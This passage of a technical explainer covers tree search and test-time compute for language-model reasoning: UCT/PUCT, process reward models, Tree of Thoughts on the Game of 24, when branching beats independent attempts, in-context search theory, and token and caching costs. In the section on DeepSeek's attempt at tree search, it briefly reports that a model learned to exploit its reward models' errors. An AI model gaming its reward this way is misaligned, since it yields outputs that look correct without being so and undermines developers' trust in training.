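3. **Roll out.** Let the model continue from a new step to a final answer, and give that answer a reward, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
4. **Back up.** Return along the path to the root, adding one visit to every step on it and updating each step's average reward.

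The selection score has to balance two aims: continuing with steps that have done well, and testing steps that have had few chances. The standard rule, called UCT, picks the step a from partial solution s that maximizes

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward of the rollouts that went through step a, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to s, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of those visits that chose a. The constant c sets how much the search favours untested steps. Suppose the search has visited a partial solution ten times, with c = 1:

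| Step | Tries | Correct rollouts | Average | Bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

The search tries B next, although A has the best average. If that rollout fails, B's score drops to 1.23 and C's rises slightly to 1.55, so the search tries C again. A step that is actually bad keeps failing, so the search visits it less and less often.

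Under this rule an untried step has an infinite bonus, so the search must try every candidate once before it repeats any. That is wasteful when a language model can propose dozens of next steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a variant called PUCT, which uses the probability $P(s,a)$ that the model itself assigns to the step:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

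After ten visits, an untried step has a bonus of 1.58c if the model considers it 50% likely and 0.03c if the model considers it 1% likely. The search can therefore ignore unlikely steps, which saves rollouts but makes it harder to find a solution the model would rarely write.

The back-up phase can record the best reward found below a step instead of the average. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues recommend the best reward for programs that a test suite can check, since one passing program is enough. They recommend the average for mathematics, where the scores are noisier, and give 16 to 128 rollouts and a depth of 8 to 20 steps as typical settings there.

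### Where the values come from

Every search rule depends on its value model. The simplest is the language model itself, prompted to rate a partial solution from 1 to 10 or to call it "sure", "likely" or "impossible". This takes no training, but it works only if the model can judge the problem. In *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025) ran beam search with self-ratings on the Game of 24. Compared with a single chain, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B from 7% to 69% but lowered that of the 8B version from 6% to 1%. They think the small model could neither rate steps accurately nor work out good ones.

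Rollouts estimate the value of a partial solution without relying on the model's own judgment of it. The model finishes the solution several times, and the share of correct endings is the estimate. Lin and colleagues used rollouts to find the point at which an attempt was lost. The estimate is rough when there are few rollouts. If the true value is 0.5, an estimate from four rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.25. Each rollout also uses as many tokens as it takes to finish the solution.

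Lin and colleagues knew the correct answers, but a search on a new problem needs another way to judge each ending. For code, a program can run tests. For mathematics, Wei and colleagues list methods that reward endings more when they agree with the majority, and methods that use a language model to grade them. Rewarding agreement with the majority can steer the search towards a common wrong answer.

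A trained process reward model avoids writing rollouts during the search, because it reads a partial solution and returns a score directly. The usual way to train one is as follows:

1. Have a language model write many solutions to problems with known answers, and split each solution into steps.
2. Give every step a label between 0 (bad) and 1 (good).
3. Train a second model to predict each label from the problem and the steps up to that point.

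With $y_t$ for the label of step t and $v_t$ for the prediction, training usually minimizes the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_t \big[\,y_t \ln v_t + (1-y_t)\ln(1-v_t)\,\big]$$

which is smallest when the predictions match the labels.

Getting the labels is difficult. People can mark each step as right or wrong, but this is slow and expensive. The alternative is to run rollouts from each step in advance, while the correct answers are available, and label the step with the share that succeed. Monte Carlo tree search can produce such labels as a by-product, since it records how often each step led to a correct answer. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one system, ReST-MCTS, that uses this to train its language model and its reward model without human labels. Wei and colleagues note that automatic labelling has so far worked mainly in narrow domains such as mathematics, where a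 program can check the final answer.

Human labels record whether a step is correct, while rollout labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from it. In the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step 4 + 9 = 13 is correct arithmetic, so a person checking for mistakes would accept it. But it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24, so every rollout from it fails. Conversely, a wrong step can get a good rollout label if the model notices and corrects its error. The chance of success is more useful for guiding a search, but the estimate applies only to the model that generated the rollouts.

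The final-answer labels that Cobbe and colleagues used for their GSM8K scorer take even less work to produce. That scorer makes a prediction after every token, so a search could also use it on unfinished solutions.

### Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24

Yao and colleagues tested beam search on 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles with GPT-4, in May 2023. Each solution has three steps, and each step combines two of the remaining numbers into one. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose these first steps, among others:

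| First step | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | yes, 4 × (10 − 4) |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | yes, 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | yes, 4 × (19 − 13) |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | no |

The model doesn't see the last column. A second prompt asks it to try a few combinations of the remaining numbers and answer "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collects three ratings per candidate and keeps the best five. Suppose 13 − 9 = 4 is kept. In the second round the model might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and in the third 4 × 6 = 24. It then writes the whole expression, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. Because the program keeps five candidates, a puzzle takes eleven proposal calls (one in the first round and five in each of the other two), plus the ratings.

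| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree search keeping one state | 45% |
| Tree search keeping five states | 74% |

About 60% of the chains of thought failed at the first step by writing something like "4 + 9" that made 24 unreachable, and they could not go back and change it. Even the search that kept only one state solved 45% of the puzzles, because it compared several first steps before choosing one. Keeping five states raised this to 74%, because the rating sometimes ranks a good step second or third.

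The 49% is the share of puzzles that at least one of 100 chains solved. A program could achieve it in practice, because checking whether an expression equals 24 is trivial. If every chain had a 4% chance of solving each puzzle, the share would be 98%. It is much lower because pass rates again vary widely between puzzles.

Yao and colleagues tested whether proposing or rating steps was harder by running the search with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one or both roles. The search solved 19% of problems when GPT-3.5 did both, 31% when GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5's proposals, and 64% when GPT-3.5 rated GPT-4's proposals. They concluded that proposing good steps was the main bottleneck. Search helped little on tasks that GPT-4 already did well. On 100 questions from each dataset, a simple version of the search raised accuracy from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions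 about general knowledge.

In the appendix, Yao and colleagues put the cost of the search at $0.74 per puzzle, compared with $0.47 for 100 chains. The search generated fewer tokens, about 5,500 against 6,700, but used far more prompt tokens because every proposal and every rating is a separate call with its own instructions and examples. The appendix lists 1,400 prompt tokens per puzzle for the search, which cannot be right given the reported cost. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 generated tokens, according to OpenAI's *Language models*, a price list from that period. At those prices, the generated tokens cost $0.33 and the remaining $0.41 pays for about 13,700 prompt tokens, so the printed figure is probably too low by a factor of ten. Per solved puzzle, the two methods cost almost the same, $1.00 for the search and $0.96 for the chains.

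These results are from 2023. The strongest newer models solve most Game of 24 problems without an external search, and the choice of model now matters much more on this game than the choice of search method. Parashar and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini solved 77% of problems when asked directly, whereas GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, solved 62% with beam search at about $0.60 a problem. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) used the same 100 puzzles as Yao and colleagues and repeated its runs up to 30 times. The best recent model solved 95.9% when asked directly, while none of ten prompting and search methods solved more than 21.3% with the small GPT-4.1 Nano.

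The Game of 24 is a toy problem. Four numbers allow only 3,888 sequences of three steps, and an ordinary program can check them all in an instant. The game is a useful test because a step can be arithmetically correct and still make 24 unreachable.

### The best shape for a tree

Beam search keeps several branches because its scores might be wrong. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) asked what a search should do if its scores were perfect. In their model, a search can extend any partial solution reached so far, and each extension takes one step. The aim is to reach a correct answer in the fewest steps on average. For each partial solution x, O(x) is the expected number of steps still needed from x under the best strategy.

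They proved that the best strategy is very simple:

1. Hold on to one partial solution, starting with the problem itself.
2. Have the model write one next step from it.
3. If the result has a lower O than the solution held, move to it. Otherwise throw it away.
4. Repeat until the answer is correct.

The resulting tree is a single path with one-step dead ends branching off it, which they call a caterpillar. The search never goes back further than the last step.

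The proof rests on a short argument. Let O(S) be the expected number of steps still needed when the search can continue from any partial solution in a set S. A new solution g gives the search another option, so the expected number of steps cannot go up. Now suppose that, after seeing g, the best plan is to continue from some older solution x and ignore everything else. Then O(S with g) = O(x). But x was already in S, so the search could have followed the same plan before it saw g, and O(S) is at most O(x). Together,

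$$O(x) = O(S \text{ with } g) \le O(S) \le O(x)$$

so all of these are equal, and the search could have worked from x all along. It therefore never gains by developing one branch and then jumping back to another.

Being able to go back can save many attempts. Suppose a solution needs ten steps in a row, and each try at a step is right half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. A search that can return to the last correct step needs two tries per step on average, or 20 in total. A single chain gets all ten steps right in only one of every 1,024 full attempts on average.

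In practice nobody knows O(x), so a search has to estimate it. Azarmehr and colleagues showed that if the errors are random and independent from one estimate to the next, a search can average several estimates and still reach the answer in a reasonable number of steps, although that number grows with the variance of the errors. If the errors can follow any pattern, a search can need exponentially many steps even when every estimate is within a few per cent of the truth. A language model's ratings probably fall somewhere between these cases. Iyengar's finding that repeated checks often accept the same wrong answer suggests that averaging would remove only part of the error.

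For this reason, the program that Azarmehr and colleagues tested is not the caterpillar from the proof. It keeps every partial solution it has seen and picks the next one to extend at random, with a probability proportional to $e^{-\hat{O}(x)}$, where $\hat{O}(x)$ is the model's own estimate of the remaining work. Promising solutions get most of the attention, but the search can still return to an older branch if it has misjudged a step. They ran it with GPT-4 on the same 100 puzzles and counted both prompt tokens and generated tokens:

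| Method | Puzzles solved | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts, five states kept | 74% | 19,200 |
| Caterpillar of Thoughts, up to 10 rounds | 78% | 14,200 |
| Caterpillar of Thoughts, up to 15 rounds | 81% | 15,300 |

The 19,200 tokens for Tree of Thoughts match its 5,500 generated tokens plus the 13,700 prompt tokens that its price implies. With 15 rounds, the new method used about a fifth fewer tokens, partly because it stops as soon as it finds a correct expression, whereas the beam search always works through every level. Yao and colleagues had already suggested stopping early to save tokens.

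The gain in accuracy is less certain. The new method was run twice on each puzzle and counted as successful if either run solved it, and a difference of seven puzzles in 100 could easily be chance. On the 20 crosswords, it solved three (15%) using 66,800 tokens per puzzle, while a version of Tree of Thoughts limited to 20 steps solved one (5%) using 73,400. The original search with 100 steps had solved four.

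## When branching beats independent attempts

Tree search beats independent attempts only if its value model can usually tell a good partial solution from a bad one. The accuracy the value model needs depends on the length of the solution, the number of options per step, and how much those options differ.

### A ten-step example

Suppose a solution has ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability 0.8, and one wrong step ruins the solution. A single attempt succeeds with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%. With four independent attempts and a perfect check of the final answers, the chance of finding a correct solution is 37%.

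The same 40 steps can instead go into a tree. At each step the model writes four options, a value model picks one, and the search continues from there. At least one of the four options is right with probability $1-0.2^4 = 0.9984$. If the value model always picks a right option when there is one, the search succeeds with probability $0.9984^{10}$, or 98%. The search needs only one right option out of four at each step, whereas an independent attempt has to get ten steps right in a row.

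Now let the value model make mistakes. Write s for the chance that an option is right, b for the number of options, n for the number of steps, and q for the chance that the value model picks a right option when at least one is present. The search then succeeds with probability

$$\Big(q\,\big[1-(1-s)^b\big]\Big)^n$$

| Value model picks a right step when one is present | Search succeeds |
|---|---|
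| 80% | 10.6% |
| 90% | 34.3% |
| 95% | 58.9% |
| 99% | 89.0% |
| 100% | 98.4% |

A value model that is right 90% of the time gives a 34% success rate, which is worse than the 37% from four independent attempts. The two methods break even when the value model is right about 91% of the time. The first row is equivalent to picking at random, since 80% of the options are right.

The longer the solution, the less accurate the value model needs to be for search to match four independent attempts. It must pick correctly about 96% of the time with five steps and about 86% with twenty. Over twenty steps, four independent attempts succeed 4.5% of the time, while a search with a 90% accurate value model succeeds 11.8%. These figures assume that the search keeps only one partial solution and that the value model judges the early steps of a long solution as accurately as the late ones.

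The example also assumes that the four options fail independently. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran beam search on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B and sampled 20 options from each partial solution. Most pairs of continuations were near-duplicates (similarity above 0.95 out of 1), and more similar continuations reached fewer different final answers. Some of this similarity is harmless, because continuations on an easy problem may be alike and all correct.

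Branching can't correct a wrong step if every sampled option repeats the mistake. Suppose that at five of the ten steps the model writes the same thing every time, right or wrong. The search then succeeds at most 33% of the time, even with a perfect value model, and it spends 15 of its 40 steps on copies. Four independent attempts fall to 26%, since they repeat the same mistakes. Huang and colleagues therefore measure how much the options at a step differ and explore less where they are alike. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-32B, this cut the tokens for one version of Monte Carlo tree search from 134,000 to 14,000 per problem, while accuracy went from 88% to 89%. It cut the tokens for beam search on the same problems by about a quarter.

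### The 90% threshold in 2024

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate a value model has to be for tree search to beat best-of-k. To control the accuracy, they scored each candidate with a program that had the right answer and returned the opposite score at random, at a rate they chose. CodeLlama-13B wrote the candidates, which were database queries and short Python programs for solving GSM8K problems.

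Tree search did worse than best-of-k when the scores were right 80% of the time or less. At 90%, its results rose sharply and it did better than best-of-k. With perfect scores, it correctly answered 76.2% of Spider, a set of database questions, compared with 71.0% for best-of-k.

The match with the 91% in the ten-step example is partly a coincidence, because the two numbers measure different things. In the example, 90% is the chance of picking a right option out of four. If the value model instead judged each option separately, with 90% of its judgments correct, and the search picked at random among the accepted options, it would pick a right step 97% of the time and succeed 74% of the time. About 72% accuracy on these separate judgments would be enough to match four independent attempts.

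Chen and colleagues needed more than that, probably because of how their search worked. It completed each partial program several times, gave the step the highest score among the completions, and stopped once a complete program had the top score. One wrong program with a flipped score could end the search. Tree search also scores many more programs than best-of-k, so it produces more false acceptances.

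Real value models of the time were not accurate enough for tree search to beat best-of-k. Given one correct and one wrong program, GPT-3.5 preferred the correct one 67% of the time on Spider. Running both programs and showing GPT-3.5 the results raised this to 90%, but tree search still scored 66.0%, against 67.0% for best-of-k. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mostly because it completed so many partial programs. In at least half of the problems that best-of-k solved and tree search did not, the value model had preferred a wrong program to a correct one. In the rest, the search had stopped before finding a correct program.

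These models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The comparison still shows that a more accurate judge improves both best-of-k and tree search, so tree search has to gain more from the better judge to justify its extra compute.

### A test on 23 mathematics benchmarks

Partial solutions in natural-language mathematics cannot be checked by running them, so the search depends on a trained scorer. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested whether such a scorer is good enough to guide the search. They generated solutions to problems from 23 mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and scored the steps with its companion process reward model. The table gives average accuracy over the benchmarks.

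| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At least one of 8 attempts correct (coverage) | 79.8% |
| Best-of-8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search keeping four partial solutions | 71.9% |
| Best-scoring of 6 options at each step | 71.6% |
| Most common answer among 8 attempts | 71.4% |
| Best-scoring of 20 options at each step | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |

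Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search differed significantly from best-of-8, but both generated considerably more tokens. Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree and returns the first one it finishes. It therefore relies heavily on comparing scores from different depths, and it did far worse than all the other methods.

The scorer, not the language model, was the weak part. The 7-point gap between coverage and best-of-8 means the model often wrote a correct solution that the scorer ranked below a wrong one. With accurate scores, going from 6 to 20 options per step should have helped, but it did not. The researchers also tried a rule that keeps sampling options until the expected improvement in the score no longer justifies another sample, which reached 71.4% at best.

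They then measured how well the score of a partial solution predicts whether the final answer is correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. In these experiments, Monte Carlo tree search used only the scores of finished solutions, which may explain why it had the best average rank among the search methods. The correlation was also higher on GSM8K and MATH, which Qwen's developers had used to train the scorer, than on the other benchmarks.

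Some of this decline would occur even with a perfect scorer, because more can go wrong after an early step. In the ten-step example, a scorer that always correctly identifies whether a solution is still on track would have a correlation of 0.88 with the outcome one step before the end, but only 0.50 five steps before. A fall from 0.5 to 0.37 is therefore weak evidence against the scorer. The 0.5 near the end is stronger evidence, because a perfect scorer's correlation would be close to 1 there.

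In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) give a general reason for such errors. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model has to score texts unlike any in its training data, and a small rewording can change its scores a lot. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one pair of models, but they expect the same result with any process reward model that has these weaknesses.

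### Where search wins at equal cost

Tree search does better than independent attempts where something can reliably judge a partial solution. The clearest case is the Game of 24, where only the remaining numbers matter. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 7B on the game and on GSM8K, and trained a value model for each task on Llama's own attempts. They compared best-of-32 with standard Monte Carlo tree search, modelled on the game program AlphaZero, and with their own variant, ReSCALE.

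| Method | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Game of 24 tokens | Game of 24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 3,500 | 53.4% | 2,500 | 54.1% |
| Standard search, small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 200–2,000 | 74.4% |
| Standard search, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% |
| Standard search, large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% |
| ReSCALE, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 57.9% | 2,000–4,000 | 83.4% |
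| ReSCALE, large | 16,000–18,000 | 58.4% | 4,000–6,000 | 85.3% |

On the Game of 24, search scored about 30 points higher than best-of-32 with a similar number of tokens. On GSM8K, it gained less than 3 points with fewer tokens than best-of-32, and 5 points with about five times as many. The Game of 24 gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the same value model chose among the 32 finished attempts. Best-of-32 might have scored higher with an exact check of the expressions.

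A larger budget made the standard search worse. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that, when it failed, it kept returning to a few steps and hardly tested the others. It then chose its next step mainly by the number of visits, so a step that looked good early could be chosen without a fair comparison. ReSCALE uses a knockout instead. With 8 options and 24 simulations, each option gets one simulation and the search drops the worse half. The remaining four get two simulations each, and the last two get four each. Removing the knockout lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 4.7 points.

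Branching also does well on programming problems. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares voting with two kinds of search, giving each method the same amount of compute per problem. One is Monte Carlo tree search, with the language model itself scoring the steps. The other is the paper's own method, in which the model splits the problem into sub-goals and writes a check for each, so that a candidate earns credit for solving part of the problem. This method also combines parts of different candidates. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three sizes of Qwen3 on AIME and on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

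| Method | AIME, 4B | AIME, 8B | AIME, 14B | LiveCodeBench, 4B | LiveCodeBench, 8B | LiveCodeBench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 28.3 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 27.8 | 26.3 | 29.4 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 30.0 | 38.3 | 43.3 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 34.0 |
| Search with sub-goals | 30.0 | 39.4 | 49.4 | 31.9 | 33.1 | 37.1 |

On programming, tree search beat majority voting with all three models, by 3 to 5 points, and checkable sub-goals added another 1 to 3. On AIME, tree search won once, tied once and lost once. The AIME set has 60 problems, so one problem is worth 1.7 points and most of the differences are too small to mean much. The comparison leaves out best-of-k, which could also run programs against tests the model wrote, so some of the gain on programming may come from checking rather than from branching.

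In their survey, Wei and colleagues similarly recommend tree search where a program can verify the result, as in mathematics with numeric answers and code with unit tests. They advise against it where scores barely correlate with correctness, where problems are short or easy, and where checking would use most of the compute. They cite gains of 10% to 40% over greedy decoding in the favourable cases, but greedy decoding uses far less compute, so these figures do not show that search is better at equal compute.

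### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

Developers can also use tree search during training to produce better solutions for a model to learn from. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how DeepSeek tried this before settling on another way to train its R1 reasoning model. The team had a model mark the separate steps of its answers, used Monte Carlo tree search guided by a value model to find solutions, and trained both models on the results. Repeating this cycle was meant to improve both models, as it had for AlphaGo.

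The team met two obstacles when it scaled this up. First, a language model can continue a text in far more ways than a chess player can move, so the team capped the number of extensions at each node, and the search could then get stuck among mediocre solutions. Second, a value model that judges fine-grained steps was hard to train, and without one the cycle could not keep improving. The team also tried process reward models in training, but found it hard to define a step or label steps correctly, and the language model learned to exploit the reward models' errors.

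The report says that tree search guided by a pre-trained value model can still improve answers after training. It adds that these failures do not prove that either approach is unworkable for training.

### Search inside one long attempt

DeepSeek trained a model with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers and did not score the steps. During training, the model's attempts grew longer, and it began to check its work, go back and try alternatives within a single attempt. Researchers call this in-context search. The model generates steps, evaluates them and selects where to resume, all in one text. Its failed tries stay in that text, whereas tree search discards pruned branches.

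DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% of a set of 2024 competition problems in one attempt, using 8,793 reasoning tokens on average. It used fewer than 7,000 on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and a vote over 16 of its attempts hardly helped, although together they used more tokens than one attempt by DeepSeek-R1. The two models differ in many ways besides search, so DeepSeek-V3 is a closer comparison. It shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1 but lacks the reasoning training, and it scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%.

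Independent attempts still help a model that searches this way. On AIME 2024, voting raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%, and at least one of 64 attempts was correct on 90.0% of the problems. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the remaining failures partly to long chains that get trapped in a wrong line of reasoning.

### When in-context search saves exponentially many attempts

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, prove that the answer depends on whether the model can find its first mistake. In their theory, a search goes as follows:

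1. The model writes a complete try at the problem.
2. If the try is wrong, the model reflects on it and marks one step as the mistake.
3. The mark makes that step less likely from then on, by a factor of $e^{-\eta}$ relative to the alternatives.
4. The model starts again, either from the beginning or from an earlier point that it has not ruled out.

Marking a step as wrong rules out more solutions the earlier the step comes. With four options at each of ten steps, marking a wrong first step rules out $4^9$ = 262,144 complete solutions, compared with one for a wrong last step.

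Branching can take far fewer tries than independent sampling when a solution has many steps. If a solution has 40 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, about one in 7,500 independent attempts succeeds. If the model instead always finds its first mistake and resumes just before it, with the same 0.8 chance at each new try, each step fails 0.25 times on average before it succeeds. That adds up to 10 failures over 40 steps, so the model needs about 11 tries.

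The general result allows for unreliable reflection. Let n be the number of steps, W the number of options at each, γ the smallest chance the model gives to a correct next step, and $p_r$ the chance that a reflection finds the first mistake after the model has already made it $m_r$ times. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model reaches a correct solution within about

$$nWm_r + \frac{nW}{p_r\,\eta}\ln\frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{p_r^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

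tries, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The first mistake in a try always branches off from a correct partial solution, and with a single correct solution there are at most nW such mistakes. Each needs about $\ln(1/\gamma)/\eta$ marks before it becomes less likely than the correct step. The number of tries therefore grows in proportion to n, whereas the number of independent attempts grows exponentially with n.

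The saving disappears if the model notices only late mistakes. Suppose reflections mark only steps in the second half of an $n$-step solution until none are left to mark there. Wolf and colleagues show that the chance of a correct first step then stays the same for $2^{n/2}$ tries, which is about a million for a 40-step solution. If reflection always marks a step within a few steps of the first mistake, the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of steps between them. Wrongly marking correct steps does less harm, since the computation needed grows only in proportion to the number of false marks per step. Reinforcing steps that look right is riskier, because rewarding a wrong step always lowers the chance of success.

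They also work out $\eta$, which sets how strongly the model should react to a mark. If a mark is right with probability $p_r$ above one half, the best value is $\eta = \ln\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}$. A model whose marks are right 90% of the time should make a step 9 times less likely after one mark and 81 times less likely after two.

The experiments support the theory only in part. Wolf and colleagues planted one error in each of a set of arithmetic and equation-solving chains and asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find the earliest wrong step. It often found the exact step and sometimes picked a later one. Real solutions can contain several errors, which are harder to locate. In another test, they took reasoning chains written by a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, cut them about every 1,000 tokens, and sampled new endings from each cut. In chains that succeeded, the share of correct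 endings generally rose as the chain went on. In chains that failed, it stayed low and fluctuated. Most self-corrections changed this share little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a great deal.

The theory also assumes that the model never resumes from a step it has already rejected. Current reasoning models sometimes do, and Wolf and colleagues found that such loops account for many of the failures. A fresh attempt starts without the rejected steps, which may be one reason voting still helps models that search within a single attempt.

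## What each remedy costs in tokens, time and memory

Most of the comparisons so far counted only generated tokens. Tree search also has to reprocess its partial solutions repeatedly and pause at every step to compare them. Two methods that generate the same number of tokens can therefore differ severalfold in price.

### The cost formulas

Commercial services charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes. Reasoning counts as output. Let P be the length of the prompt, L the length of a solution including its reasoning, and $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ the prices of one input and one output token. One attempt costs

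$$P\,c_{\text{in}} + L\,c_{\text{out}}$$

A vote over k attempts costs k times as much, because counting the votes is almost free. Best-of-k adds a scoring pass, in which the reward model reads the problem together with each attempt:

$$k(P\,c_{\text{in}} + L\,c_{\text{out}}) + k(P+L)\,c_{\text{in}}$$

This formula charges the scorer at the same input price and ignores the score itself, which takes a token or two to write.

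A beam search splits the solution into D steps of L/D tokens and writes m candidates at each step, counted over all the partial solutions it keeps. To write a candidate, the language model first reads the problem and the steps so far. The scorer then reads the same text plus the new step. Over all D steps, the search costs

$$mL\,c_{\text{out}} + m\left(DP + \tfrac{L(D-1)}{2}\right)c_{\text{in}} + m\left(DP + \tfrac{L(D+1)}{2}\right)c_{\text{in}}$$

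The second term counts the tokens the language model reads, and the third counts the tokens the scorer reads. With a short prompt, the search reads about D tokens for every token it writes, however long the solution is.

The estimates assume a 500-token prompt, a 4,000-token solution, 16 attempts or candidates, and 20 steps. The dollar figures use the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, without caching.

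| Method | Tokens written | Tokens the language model reads | Tokens the scorer reads | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 4,000 | 500 | 0 | $0.21 |
| Vote over 16 attempts | 64,000 | 8,000 | 0 | $3.28 |
| Best-of-16 | 64,000 | 8,000 | 72,000 | $4.00 |
| Beam search | 64,000 | 768,000 | 832,000 | $19.20 |

Best-of-16 and the beam search both generate 64,000 tokens, but the beam search costs almost five times as much because it makes 320 scoring calls instead of 16, most of them on text the scorer has already processed. Input tokens also made up more than half the price of Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24.

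The dollar figures are only an illustration. OpenAI bills users for reasoning tokens but does not show them, so users could not branch in the middle of this model's reasoning. A dedicated reward model is also usually smaller and cheaper than the model that writes the solutions. If the scorer's tokens cost a tenth as much, best-of-16 would cost $3.35 and the beam search $11.71.

Solutions of 4,000 tokens are short for a reasoning model. In *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026), a budget of 100,000 tokens covers about 5.4 attempts by a Qwen model or 4.6 by a Llama model, or roughly 18,500 and 21,700 tokens per attempt. Sixteen attempts of that length take about 300,000 to 350,000 tokens.

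### Prefix caching

When a language model reads a text, it computes a set of vectors for each token, called keys and values, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two texts begin the same way, a program can compute the vectors for the shared beginning once, keep them, and start the second text at the point where the two diverge. This is prefix caching. In the example, it cuts the number of tokens that the models have to process as follows:

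| Reading | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 16 independent attempts | 8,000 | 500 |
| Scorer, best-of-16 | 72,000 | 64,500 |
| Language model, beam search | 768,000 | 500 |
| Scorer, beam search | 832,000 | 64,500 |

Caching reduces the number of tokens the scorer processes in the beam search by 92%, but it hardly helps the best-of-16 scorer because the attempts share only the 500-token prompt. With caching, both scorers process 64,500 tokens, since each processes the prompt and every generated token once. The language model in the search has no new input to process after the prompt, because the vectors for the steps it generated are already in its cache.

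A developer who runs the models on their own hardware can therefore run a beam search with about as much computation as best-of-16. A commercial service still charges for cached text. For GPT-6 Astra, reading a cached token costs a tenth of the input price, and storing a new one costs 1.25 times the input price. If the service caches prompts this short and the search keeps four partial solutions at each step, the vote costs $3.21, best-of-16 costs $3.87 and the beam search costs $5.72, including about $1.50 for re-reading cached text.

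These savings require the shared text to come first in the prompt and match exactly. When a judge compares several candidates in one prompt, as in the writing task in Tree of Thoughts, successive calls have little text in common.

### Waiting time

Independent attempts can run at the same time if enough hardware is free. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) distinguishes total tokens, which measure the computation, from sequential tokens, which a model must write one after another. The number of sequential tokens sets the shortest possible wait. For k independent attempts, the number of sequential tokens equals the length of the longest attempt.

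A beam search must finish and score all the candidates for one step before starting the next, so over 20 steps it waits for the longest candidate 20 times. Suppose step lengths are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 60. The longest of 16 candidates for a step then averages about 306 tokens, so the beam search waits for about 6,120 tokens over 20 steps, plus 20 rounds of scoring. The longest of 16 complete, independent attempts averages about 4,470 tokens, which is less because short steps in an attempt can offset long ones.

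Monte Carlo tree search can take much longer, because it uses the results of earlier rounds to choose which branch to explore next. A program can run several rounds at once, but it then chooses some branches without the latest results.

Real attempts vary in length far more than in this example, and the vote must wait for any attempt that runs to the token limit. Hariri and colleagues measured that 16% of gpt-oss-20b's attempts were cut off at the limit. If cut-offs were spread evenly over the problems, 94% of votes over 16 attempts would include at least one. The true share is lower because cut-offs cluster on hard problems.

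To get around this, Agarwal and colleagues tested starting N attempts, stopping once k have finished, and voting among those k. In the example, eight of the 16 attempts have finished by about 3,980 tokens, slightly sooner than an average single attempt finishes. Stopping there saves little computation because the other eight are nearly done. The method also favours short attempts, which are not better for every model.

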